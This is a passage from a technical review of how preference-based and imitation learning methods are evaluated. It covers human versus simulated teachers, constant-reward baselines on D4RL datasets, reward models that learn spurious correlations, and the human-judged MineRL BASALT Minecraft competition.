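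Results from robomimic, a robot-learning benchmark that Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021, are consistent with these findings. An offline reinforcement-learning method called BCQ did better than imitation by a network with a memory of recent observations when both learned from recordings of trained agents, but worse when they learned from human demonstrations. The recordings of agents came from several stages of training and included a lot of poor behaviour, so the two kinds of data differed in quality as well as in source.

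### Worse training data or misleading evaluation

Synthetic demonstrations can also be worse to learn from. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that solves tasks with a simulated robot arm. The program has information that a camera doesn't provide, such as the exact position of every object, and a language model revises its plan when an attempt fails. The researchers used the program to collect 50 successful demonstrations for each of 29 tasks. They then trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, to imitate these demonstrations. For comparison, they trained the same model on 50 human demonstrations per task.

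| Training | Success with synthetic demonstrations | Success with human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56.7% | 97.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 96.0% | 97.4% |

The program's movements were jerkier than people's and more often reached the arm's limits. On ten of the tasks, the researchers restricted the program to human speeds and collected new demonstrations. Success after imitation rose from 55.3% to 60.2%, compared with 97.8% for human demonstrations. Jerky movement therefore explains only a small part of the gap, and the researchers don't know what explains the rest.

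Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap, but its reward was the simulator's own test of whether the task was complete, which the researchers also used to score the model. This approach can be used only when someone has already written the success criterion as code.

The 41-point gap is strong evidence about training data, but it doesn't show that experiments with synthetic demonstrations mislead researchers about which method to choose. If every imitation method lost 41 points with synthetic demonstrations, the scores would be too pessimistic, but the ranking would stay the same. Kingetsu and colleagues tested only one imitation method, so their results can't show whether the ranking would change. Unlike in the Walker study, the synthetic source made results look worse here.

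Synthetic demonstrations can still be useful when there are no human ones. For a second set of 57 tasks, Kingetsu and colleagues used an existing benchmark to change the positions of objects or the goals. A model trained on human demonstrations of the original tasks never succeeded on 27 of the altered tasks. After training on new synthetic demonstrations, it had some success on all 27, even before reinforcement learning. The experiments took place in simulation, and success again meant passing the simulator's test.

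### Smaller paired comparisons

Several papers that propose a new preference-learning method also briefly compare people with a simulated teacher, as the 2017 experiments did. Two of these papers are about offline learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Their comparisons are cleaner than the Walker study's because both teachers can judge clips from the same recordings throughout training.

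An, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced DPPO in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. DPPO trains a policy to resemble the preferred clips more than the rejected ones, without a reward model. They compared it with two methods that share a reward model but use different reinforcement-learning algorithms, IQL and CQL. With human labels on six datasets of simulated walking and running, DPPO averaged 78.8, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2.

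The researchers then repeated the comparison with an oracle. DPPO and the IQL version scored about as well as before, but the CQL version did much worse. CQL was already last, so only the margins changed. Someone who saw only the oracle results would have thought the CQL version far less suitable for human feedback than it was. Replacing people with an oracle doesn't always raise an algorithm's score, and the effect can differ between two algorithms that learn from the same labels. An and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of teacher as interchangeable.

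*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests VOTP, a method that starts from only ten labelled comparisons. VOTP uses a video model to find similar clips among thousands of unlabelled pairs, and labels those pairs to match. The researchers ran it with an oracle and with people as the teacher on seven datasets, three with Hopper or Walker and four with a robot arm.

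| Dataset | Oracle | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly expert behaviour | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, partly expert behaviour | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Walker, behaviour from early training | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The oracle's small advantage in the overall average comes entirely from the two Walker datasets. Without them, the averages are 75.2 for the oracle and 75.6 for people. Each dataset has only ten labels, so one unusual answer is a tenth of the data, and VOTP spreads its influence to thousands of other pairs. The drop on Walker might therefore reflect a few labels rather than a general difficulty in judging that robot.

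The table also leaves out a dataset on which the oracle did badly. Luu and colleagues mention in a footnote that oracle labels were ineffective on a second Hopper dataset, regardless of the number of labels or the method. They switched to human labels there, and VOTP scored 91.1. Including an oracle result for this dataset would probably have moved the average in people's favour. Replacing people with an oracle would have made an effective method look like a failure on this dataset.

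The paired results cover only VOTP, so they can't show whether the ranking of methods would change. The researchers also compared methods on a real robot arm using human labels. VOTP lifted a banana in 80% of attempts and opened a drawer in 70%, while a version without the copied labels succeeded in 50% of attempts at each task. VOTP also did better in simulation, so the ranking was the same, but each robot-arm percentage comes from only ten attempts.

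Kharyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study where eight people rated clips. Their method, R4, trains the reward model to put clips in the same order as the ratings, while the rival method assigns each rating a fixed range of returns. R4 did better with simulated ratings and with human ones. Its average return on Hopper was 1,410, against 724 for the rival. On Reacher it was −27.7 against −44.6, where values nearer zero are better. Simulated ratings gave R4 slightly higher returns than human ratings did, but they did not change which method won.

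The simulated experiments, however, compared R4 with four other methods, and the human study included only one of those four. An and colleagues compared three methods. With so few methods, the ranking has little room to change, especially when one method is well ahead. Rankings are more likely to change among methods with similar scores, which are the ones researchers most need a benchmark to distinguish.

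The design of a human study can also reduce the differences between people and simulated teachers that the study is supposed to reveal. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window, and the learner received 400 answers in total. The method starts from a rough, hand-written reward and uses people's answers to correct it. It learned faster than PEBBLE, which starts without one. But the screen showed each clip's total reward above the animation, presumably calculated from the benchmark reward. The researchers meant the number only as a "soft reference", since people don't judge by return alone. They also asked the volunteers to avoid ties.

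Both decisions make people's answers more like an oracle's. In the delivery game, people who saw each clip's summed reward gave answers that fitted the summed-reward model better. Metcalf and colleagues also found that ties were the main difference between their crowd's early labels and the oracle's. The main results don't include a run with a simulated teacher on the window task, so they don't show how much these volunteers differed from an oracle. Counting how often the volunteers chose the clip with the higher number would be a simple way to find out.

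## Control benchmarks that a constant reward can pass

Comparing people with simulated teachers only makes sense if the teacher's answers affect the final score. On some popular benchmarks, they hardly affect it. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) removed all reward information from 17 standard datasets and trained agents on them. On most of the datasets, the agents lost little or no performance.

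### Learning from a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed record of behaviour, which contains each situation, the action taken, what happened next and usually the reward. This approach suits tasks where trial and error would be slow or dangerous.

D4RL, a widely used collection of such records, has several datasets for each simulated robot. The "expert" data come from a well-trained agent, the "medium" data from a partly trained one, and the "random" data from one that acts at random. The "medium-replay" data mix behaviour from many stages of training, and the "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert behaviour.

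To test preference learning on D4RL, researchers replace the recorded rewards with rewards learned from a teacher's comparisons of recorded clips, then train a policy on the relabelled data. The policy might have done just as well without the learned reward, so a high benchmark return doesn't by itself show that the learned reward is good, though researchers usually conclude that it is.

### The trivial-reward test

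Shin and colleagues checked this by replacing every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward. Both rewards are trivial because a constant carries no information about the task. They tried four common offline algorithms and published detailed scores for one, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three runs.

They summarised the loss on each dataset as a degradation percentage:

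$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(B - T_{\text{best}},\ 0)}{B - T_{\text{worst}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $B$ is the score with the benchmark reward. $T_{\text{best}}$ and $T_{\text{worst}}$ are the highest and lowest of three other scores: the two with trivial rewards and the score of a policy that acts at random. A degradation of 0% means the benchmark reward gave no advantage.

| | Halfcheetah-medium | Maze2d-umaze |
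|---|---|---|
| Benchmark reward | 4,096.0 | 104.4 |
| Average reward at every step | 3,984.4 | 56.5 |
| Zero at every step | 3,898.3 | 55.0 |
| Random actions | −285.8 | 49.5 |
| Degradation | 111.6 / 4,381.8 = 2.5% | 47.9 / 54.9 = 87.2% |

The paper prints 87.3% for the maze, presumably calculated from unrounded scores.

Halfcheetah is the Cheetah robot from the 2017 experiments, and its medium dataset already shows the robot running. In the maze, the agent has to steer a ball to a fixed target, but the dataset shows the ball travelling between random places. Without a reward, the agent cannot learn which place is the target.

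Shin and colleagues considered a dataset suitable for testing reward learning if its degradation was above 20%. They selected five of the 17 datasets: two mazes, a traffic-merging task, the random Halfcheetah data and one of three datasets in which a robot arm works in a kitchen. On four of the five Hopper datasets, the average reward led to a higher score than the benchmark reward.

The kitchen figures are doubtful. For Kitchen-complete, the selected dataset, the printed scores are 0.3 with both the benchmark reward and zero reward. That gives a degradation of 0%, but the printed figure is 25%. Scores of 0.33 and 0.25 before rounding would explain the difference. For Kitchen-mixed, the average reward scored 0.5 and the benchmark reward 0.3, so the formula gives 0%, but the printed figure is 16.7%. Rounding can't explain that difference.

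Shin and colleagues also trained agents on rewards learned from an oracle's comparisons. They rescaled the scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and an agent trained on the benchmark reward gets 100. The first column below shows the scores of their constant-reward agents on the same scale.

| Dataset | Average reward at every step | Learned reward, random comparisons | Learned reward, selected comparisons |
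|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 103.6 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| Halfcheetah-medium | 97.5 | 102.2 | 103.0 |
| Maze2d-umaze | 12.8 | 78.2 | 93.5 |

For the last column, the researchers trained several reward models and asked the oracle about the clips on which the models disagreed most. The scores for Hopper and the maze are almost identical, but only the maze score is good evidence of reward learning. With at most 15 comparisons, the maze agent scored far above what a constant reward achieves, while the Hopper agent would have done better with a constant reward.

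Insensitive datasets also make it hard to tell methods apart. Five ways of choosing comparisons scored between 89.4 and 93.6 on Hopper-medium, but between 61.3 and 93.5 in the maze.

One way to avoid this problem is to train agents for several goals on the same recorded data. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of a cart moving at random with a pole attached, then used preferences to train one agent to spin the pole clockwise and another anticlockwise. In the recorded data, the pole spun each way for about 72 of every 200 steps. The clockwise agent spun it in the intended direction for 128 steps, and the anticlockwise agent for 190. As in the two Enduro experiments, the preferences must have made the difference, because everything else was the same.

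### When learning becomes copying

AWR trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, but gives some of them more weight than others. The weight of an action is

$$w = e^{(R - V)/\tau}$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action in the record, $V$ is the return AWR expects from that situation, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the difference counts. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V$ are both zero and every action has a weight of 1. The algorithm then simply copies the record, a method called behavioural cloning. If the record contains only expert behaviour, a good copy is all the agent needs.

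Shin and colleagues write that trivial rewards often lead to expert performance on expert data, but their AWR scores don't show this. On the expert Halfcheetah data, AWR scored 468 with the benchmark reward and 511 with a constant reward set to the average. The two scores were close only because both agents did badly, far below the 4,096 that AWR reached on the medium data.

A nonzero constant reward can give the agent extra information if episodes vary in length. Suppose every step earns 1, and the record contains two attempts from the same situation. In one, the agent stays upright for another 100 steps, and in the other it falls after 20. AWR uses the average, 60, as its baseline, so the differences are +40 and −40. If $\tau$ is 20, the weights are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, so the agent mostly copies the longer attempt and learns not to fall.

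The published scores fit this explanation. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, and policies trained with the average reward outscored those trained with zero reward on all five Hopper datasets. Halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, and there the average reward did better on only three of five datasets.

### Why wrong rewards can be enough

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that agents can do better than the recorded behaviour without a useful reward, which copying doesn't explain. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using the benchmark reward and three wrong ones: zero, a random number at each step, and the benchmark reward with its sign reversed. On Hopper, agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than both the recorded behaviour and a straight copy of it.

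Li, Misra and colleagues attribute this to the pessimism of many offline algorithms, which assume the worst about actions that aren't in the record because the agent can't find out what happens after them. The agent therefore learns to stay in situations that the record covers, which they call a survival instinct. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, so an agent that avoids unrecorded situations has to stay upright. In Hopper-medium, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length, so staying upright accounts for most of the score.

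The assumed penalty can keep the agent hopping even with the reversed reward. Suppose hopping well now gives a reward of −0.5 per step, and the algorithm uses an assumed reward of −1 per step for anything outside the record. Hopping for 1,000 steps gives a total of −500. Falling after 100 steps gives −50 for the hopping and an assumed −900 for the remaining steps, a total of −950, so the agent keeps hopping.

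Li, Misra and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \tilde V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the record}$$

where $\tilde V(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under whatever reward the researchers supplied. If every policy that stays within the record is nearly optimal, the supplied reward makes little difference. If some of those policies are bad, the agent needs a good reward to avoid them.

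In the experiments, all five algorithms reached expert level on the expert Halfcheetah and Walker data even when trained with wrong rewards, which is better evidence for the copying explanation than the AWR scores. On the other Halfcheetah datasets, training with wrong rewards in most cases did at best about as well as the recorded behaviour, because no recording ends early. It also generally did worse than training with the benchmark reward on the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker, which contain many ways of staying upright, not all of them good.

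Robot-arm tasks can have the same weakness. Li, Misra and colleagues recorded scripted attempts at 15 tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Failed attempts stopped after 500 steps, while the algorithms treated successful ones as continuing forever, which pushed pessimistic agents towards success. With wrong rewards, the two most pessimistic algorithms generally did at least as well as behavioural cloning.

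These results qualify the 2.5% figure for Halfcheetah-medium. A constant reward may do well because the recorded behavior is good enough to copy, or because the algorithm makes little use of a better reward. With AWR, the benchmark reward barely improved on copying. An algorithm that makes better use of rewards could show a larger gap on the same data, so a dataset's sensitivity to the reward may depend on the algorithm.

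### Episode endings in online training

Agents that learn by trial and error can also pick up a task from how episodes end. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested $-\ln(1-D)$, a common reward formula in adversarial imitation learning, in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. They gave the agent no demonstrations and fixed the discriminator's estimate $D$ at 0.5, so every step earned the same reward of about 0.69. On Hopper, the agent still reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning.

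A positive constant reward and the benchmark's own reward both encourage the agent to stay up. According to *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), Hopper's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions, plus 1 for every step except the one on which it falls. A robot that stood still for a full episode of 1,000 steps would therefore earn about 1,000. The constant-reward agent may have scored a third of the expert's return without learning to hop.

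A negative constant has the opposite effect, because the agent loses less by ending the episode quickly. This helps if success is the only way to end the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that an imitation method with negative rewards can solve grid tasks that end only at the goal, so the researchers also tested it on tasks that can end in other ways. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) provides small diagnostic tasks that reveal either bias.

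Whether the bias helps or hurts depends on the task. Kostrikov and colleagues used the formula that had done well on Hopper to teach a robot arm to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible. This time they trained the discriminator and provided 600 human demonstrations, but the agent failed completely because every extra step earned it more reward. The agent learned to imitate the demonstrations after they changed the method to also learn a reward for the end of an episode.

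Preference learning can have the same problem, because comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal a constant error in the learned reward. The size of that error depends on how the researchers initialise and scale the reward model, not on the teacher. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. But Knox and colleagues advise researchers who fix episode length to explain how this affects which policies count as best.

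### Accurate reward models that teach bad behaviour

Another way to check a reward model is to hold back some of the teacher's comparisons and count how many it predicts correctly. This tests the reward model without involving the agent, so neither copying nor episode endings can inflate the result. But Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that reward models can do very well on this test and still lead agents to learn the wrong behaviour.

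They used three simulated tasks: Reacher, the arm-and-target task from the 2017 experiments; Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons, then used the learned reward to train agents by trial and error.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the benchmark reward |
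|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

An oracle supplied the labels, so human error wasn't the cause. The agents didn't simply fail to maximise the learned reward either. In Reacher, the agent trained on the reward model had an average return of 45.0 under that model, while the agent trained on the benchmark reward had 3.4, even though it was much better at the task.

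The reward models had learned spurious correlations, patterns that held in the recorded behaviour but had nothing to do with the goal. In the Feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached the face from the front. Suppose its position is +30 centimetres at the start, 0 at the mouth and −20 behind the head. The correct rule is to reduce the distance from 0, but "make the number smaller" fits almost every recording equally well. An agent trained on the second rule moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

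In the Reacher recordings, faster rotation went with slightly higher reward, so the agent folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of an arm reaching the target. But the agent spun much faster than any arm in the recordings, and at that speed the small bonus for rotating faster outweighed everything else. In Itch Scratching, the agent waved the last section of its arm in a circle near the itch.

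Held-out comparisons can't reveal these errors if they come from the same kind of recordings as the training data. An agent trained on the learned reward reaches situations that the recordings don't cover, and training steers it toward those where the learned reward is highest. Tien and colleagues also tested teachers with B-Pref's faults. The reward models trained on answers from Stoc and Skip predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as the one trained on the oracle's answers, but produced far worse agents.

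Removing information irrelevant to the goal, such as joint speed, greatly improved performance on Reacher. It didn't help with Feeding, because the robot needs to know where the spoon is. When the reward model for Feeding couldn't observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled its contents. An agent trained on the benchmark reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information.

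These experiments collected all the comparisons before the agent started training. In the 2017 loop, a teacher would have seen the spinning arm and could have corrected the reward model. Tien and colleagues agree that collecting feedback during training may help, but they explored it only briefly.

Offline training might hide these errors. A pessimistic agent that stays close to the recorded behaviour may never move the spoon behind the person's head, so it could score well with a reward that would fail in trial-and-error training. This protection is hard to add to other methods. Tien and colleagues tried penalising their agents for leaving the range of the recordings, but the agents performed worse because they exploited the penalty too.

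### Trivial-reward baselines in recent papers

Two recent papers on preference learning still use the Hopper and Walker datasets, but only one reports how well an agent does with a trivial reward. Luu and colleagues tested VOTP in 2026 on the medium-replay and medium-expert data for both robots. Their main results compare VOTP with eight other preference-learning methods, the benchmark reward and a larger set of oracle labels, but not with a constant reward.

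A constant-reward run would be most useful on the medium-expert data. On Walker's medium-expert data, a simpler method trained on the same ten labels, without VOTP's copied ones, scored 103.4, compared with 108.1 for VOTP and 109.9 for the benchmark reward. Without a constant-reward run, we can't tell how much of that 103.4 depended on the labels. VOTP also scored similarly with human and oracle labels on Hopper's medium-expert data, which may mean that people teach as well as an oracle or that the labels barely matter. On Walker's medium-replay data, the simpler method scored 32.4 and VOTP scored 66.3, so the copied labels clearly helped.

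Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) did include constant and random rewards in *TROFI*. Their method learns a reward from ranked recordings, then trains a policy with TD3+BC, an offline algorithm. They tested it on 12 D4RL datasets and a 3D video game. The average score over all 13 was 36 with a constant reward, 79 with the benchmark reward and 81 with the learned one. On Halfcheetah-medium, the constant reward scored 26.8 and the benchmark reward 48.2, a much larger gap than Shin and colleagues found with AWR. A trivial-reward baseline from an earlier paper therefore can't replace one run with the algorithm under test.

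The baselines also weaken Sestini and colleagues' conclusion from the video-game result that human rankings can replace a complex hand-written reward. TROFI scored 34.5 and the benchmark reward 34.4, but the constant scored 33.1 and behavioural cloning 33.8, so almost any reasonable use of this record would have produced a similar score. The researchers also computed the rankings from the game's reward instead of collecting them from people.

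## Minecraft tasks with no reward function, judged by people

If a benchmark has no written reward, researchers can't use one to simulate the teacher, tune their methods or score the result. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a benchmark, with four tasks in the video game Minecraft. Each task is described in a short paragraph of English. People read the paragraph, watch recordings of two agents attempting the task, and decide which did better. The competition ran in 2021 and 2022.

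### Four tasks and a set of demonstrations

Minecraft players explore a world made of blocks, which they can dig up and build with, and they choose their own goals. The tasks changed slightly between the two competitions. In 2022 they were:

- **Find a cave.** The agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to find a natural cave without digging down to one.
- **Make a waterfall.** The agent starts in the mountains with a bucket of water. It has five minutes to build a beautiful waterfall and "take a scenic picture" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the picture is whatever the agent is looking at when it ends the episode.
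- **Build an animal pen.** The agent has five minutes to build a pen next to a village house. The pen needs a gate and at least two animals of one kind, and the agent mustn't harm the village.
- **Build a house.** The agent has twelve minutes to add a house in the style of the village, again without doing harm, and then show it from all sides.

Teams could use any method, including hand-written code, but they couldn't extract extra information from the game's internals. Minecraft keeps an exact record of every block and animal. A program with access to that record could probably check whether a pen is closed and contains two sheep, but it would still be hard to write code that measures whether a waterfall is beautiful. Shah and colleagues banned this access because the real world has no equivalent record. As with the 2017 backflip, whether a task has "no reward function" depends partly on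 what its designers allow.

The organisers also supplied recordings of people doing the tasks. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 set, which has 13,928 videos totalling 361 hours. The paper counts a demonstration as successful if the player ended the episode instead of dying or running out of time. By this measure, 95% of the demonstrations succeeded.

The written success criterion for finding a cave misjudges some recordings. It counts one as a success because the player ended the episode in under two seconds, probably by accident. It counts 67 others as failures because the player found a cave but kept exploring. Such cases are rare, but they show how hard it is to write a rule even for the simplest of the four tasks.

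### The case against Atari and simulated robots

Shah and colleagues argue that common benchmarks reveal too much about the goal, citing the curiosity-driven Atari agents and the constant-reward Hopper agent. A Minecraft agent can survive in a village without building anything, so it cannot learn from survival alone that it should build a house or a pen. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* similarly criticizes standard imitation learning tasks, where the demonstrator's intent is often trivial.

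Researchers can also use a written reward to adjust their method. Suppose a researcher has ten demonstrations of the Cheetah robot running and suspects that some do more harm than good. The researcher trains one agent on all ten, then ten more agents, leaving out a different demonstration each time. The first agent has a return of 3,000. Leaving out the fourth demonstration raises the return to 3,300, leaving out the seventh raises it to 3,200, and leaving out any other lowers it. The researcher drops both the fourth and the seventh, trains a final agent and reports a return of 3,400.

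The agent learned only from demonstrations and never had access to the benchmark reward, but the researcher used that reward to find out which demonstrations to trust. Some of the improvement may also be luck, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Someone who wants a robot to make beautiful waterfalls can't use this procedure, because that task has no reward for comparing results.

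In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues say that most imitation learning research assumes the reward is available for choosing hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training. They call this unrealistic, because anyone who had the reward could train the agent on it directly.

Researchers can still tune their agents on BASALT by watching the recordings themselves or paying people to compare them, but tuning is much more expensive. Shah and colleagues expected to spend about $100 on judging each submission, which contained an agent for each of the four tasks. In 2022, judging 17 entries cost $14,849, or about $870 each. At that price, judging the eleven agents in the Cheetah example would cost about $9,600, and telling similar agents apart might take more comparisons.

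Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that, without a reward function, teams found it hard to tell whether a change had improved their agent. A public leaderboard was supposed to help, but it had too few comparisons, and the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's.

The organisers suggested going back to a simulated teacher during development. TreeChop, an existing Minecraft task, has a reward function, and the 2021 proposal recommends feeding that reward into the Bradley–Terry formula to generate comparisons. This lets a team find bugs without paying people to compare behaviour. It might also lead the team to choose settings that work better with simulated answers than with human ones. But people judge the final agents on other tasks, so a bad choice would lower the team's score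 instead of inflating it.

### How TrueSkill turns comparisons into ratings

BASALT calculates its scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed to match players in online games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, present it as a generalisation of Elo ratings that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The system describes a player's skill with a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. It assumes that performance varies from game to game around the player's true skill, with standard deviation $\beta$. A player wins if their performance is better by more than a margin $\varepsilon$, and smaller differences are draws. If the true skills of A and B are $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

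$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B - \varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. On the scale that Microsoft used for its Xbox Live service, $\beta$ is about 4.17. If A's skill is 4 points higher than B's and the margin is 1, A wins 69% of the time, B wins 20%, and 11% of games are draws.

After each game, the system adjusts both ratings to fit the result. New Xbox players started with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33. If one new player beats another and draws aren't possible, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to 7.2. The means change more after surprising results and less for players with well-established ratings.

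In BASALT the players are agents, and a game is one judge's comparison of two recordings made in the same Minecraft world. The organisers chose pairs that would reduce the uncertainty most. They then put the ratings for each task on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu - \text{average of all means}}{\max(\text{standard deviation of all means},\ 1)}$$

An entry's overall score is the average of its four task scores. The 1 in the formula keeps tiny differences from looking large when all the agents perform alike, and it reduces the influence of a task on which no agent makes much progress. In 2021, scores for building a house, the hardest task, ranged only from −0.12 to 0.18, so that task had little effect on who won.

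These scores are relative, so an agent can come first without ever completing the task. Scores from different years aren't comparable because the competitors were different.

### What won in 2021 and 2022

The first competition had about 300 registered participants, and ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. The table shows the top three and the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline.

| 2021 task | KAIROS (first) | Obsidian (second) | NotYourRL (third) | Baseline |
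|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, compared with 0.74 for Obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. Shah and colleagues think another round of judging might have ranked the top three differently. They didn't score human players that year, but they note that even the best agents found caves far less often than people do.

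Much of the KAIROS system was hand-written. The team trained one network on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise things such as caves and water, and another to walk around by imitating the demonstrations. A hand-designed controller decided when to switch between subtasks, and scripts carried out the subtasks the team couldn't get the agent to learn. For example, a script ended the episode when the first network was confident that the agent was in a cave. Obsidian relied on imitation for all four tasks and used little hand-written knowledge.

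The NotYourRL team planned to learn a reward from human preferences, but ran out of time and wrote a program to generate the preferences instead. The program ranked human demonstrations above the agent's clips, the agent's clips above random behaviour, and later clips above earlier ones. The resulting reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task, yet training on it didn't visibly improve the agent. The team submitted an agent trained only by imitation. On a benchmark with a written reward, the team could have used that reward to generate the preferences. These tasks had none, so the team had to guess what people would like, and the guesses were apparently too crude to teach the tasks.

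None of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback, so the competition tested hand-written code and learning from demonstrations more than learning from comparisons.

In 2022 the organisers also supplied VPT, an OpenAI model that could already move around the Minecraft world. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 446 participants in 63 teams. This time the judges also compared the agents with two expert players, who both co-wrote the later BEDD paper, and with an agent that acted randomly.

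| 2022 entry | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human player 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
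| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp's average was about 40% of the way from the baseline's to that of the two human players. (The paper's text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, which matches neither the average nor the sum of its task scores.)

GoUp also combined trained networks with scripts. It used VPT to move around and image recognition to find caves, animals and flat ground. It built houses by running fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most similar to its own situation and copied what the player did next. The voggite team improved on behavioural cloning by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as pouring water, and added some hand-written rules.

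KAIROS, the previous winner, switched to a method that learns from both demonstrations and human comparisons, and scored slightly below the baseline. This is weak evidence against learning from comparisons, because the team had limited time and computing power to get a new algorithm working with a large model. But a team that wanted to win had good reason to write scripts, because the tasks were fixed and known in advance. GoUp, for example, had to work out how to build a house only once.

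Shah and colleagues hoped that four different tasks would favour general methods. They also chose to count any way of solving the tasks as progress. Milani and colleagues describe a tension in the 2022 competition between this open scoring and the aim of promoting human feedback. They dealt with it by awarding separate research prizes, one of which went to KAIROS. A BASALT score measures how well a whole system satisfies the judges. Researchers would have to run the same system without human feedback to find out how much the feedback contributed.

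### What the judges were asked

*BEDD* contains the 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 judging, which took 65 people 273 hours. The judges were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a quiz about Minecraft. The organisers removed another 417 answers, mostly because the written explanations were duplicated or irrelevant.

Besides choosing the better player overall, judges answered more specific questions. For the waterfall task, they recorded whether each player had made a waterfall and whether the video ended with a view of it. They also compared the players' efficiency, the waterfalls' locations and the quality of the pictures, and said which player seemed more human. Finally, they explained their overall choice in at least 100 characters.

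GoUp scored 1.21 on the waterfall task, by far the highest of any AI agent. From these extra answers, Milani and colleagues found that it created waterfalls at a rate closer to that of the human players, but did poorly on everything else, including the location and the picture. Making a waterfall at all probably decided many of the comparisons, since an agent without one had nothing to photograph.

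The questions also allow a check on the judges. An agent that acts at random hardly does anything, so it should do badly on every question except the one about harming the village. If judges cared mostly about avoiding harm, an idle agent could win. That would be the same flaw as in a benchmark where an agent trained on a constant reward can do well. The random agent's low ratings show that judges didn't favor inactivity.

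### How one rating combines several qualities

The instructions didn't tell judges how to weigh a beautiful waterfall against a good picture. If one agent makes a waterfall every time but photographs it badly, and another succeeds half the time but takes lovely pictures, which agent is better depends on the judge. Some judges explained such choices in writing. One preferred a player who had built a house out of the wrong kind of block. Another chose a player who hadn't finished the waterfall task but at least knew how to move around, because the opponent couldn't climb the mountain. Both choices count as wins, although only the first player had built what the task asked for.

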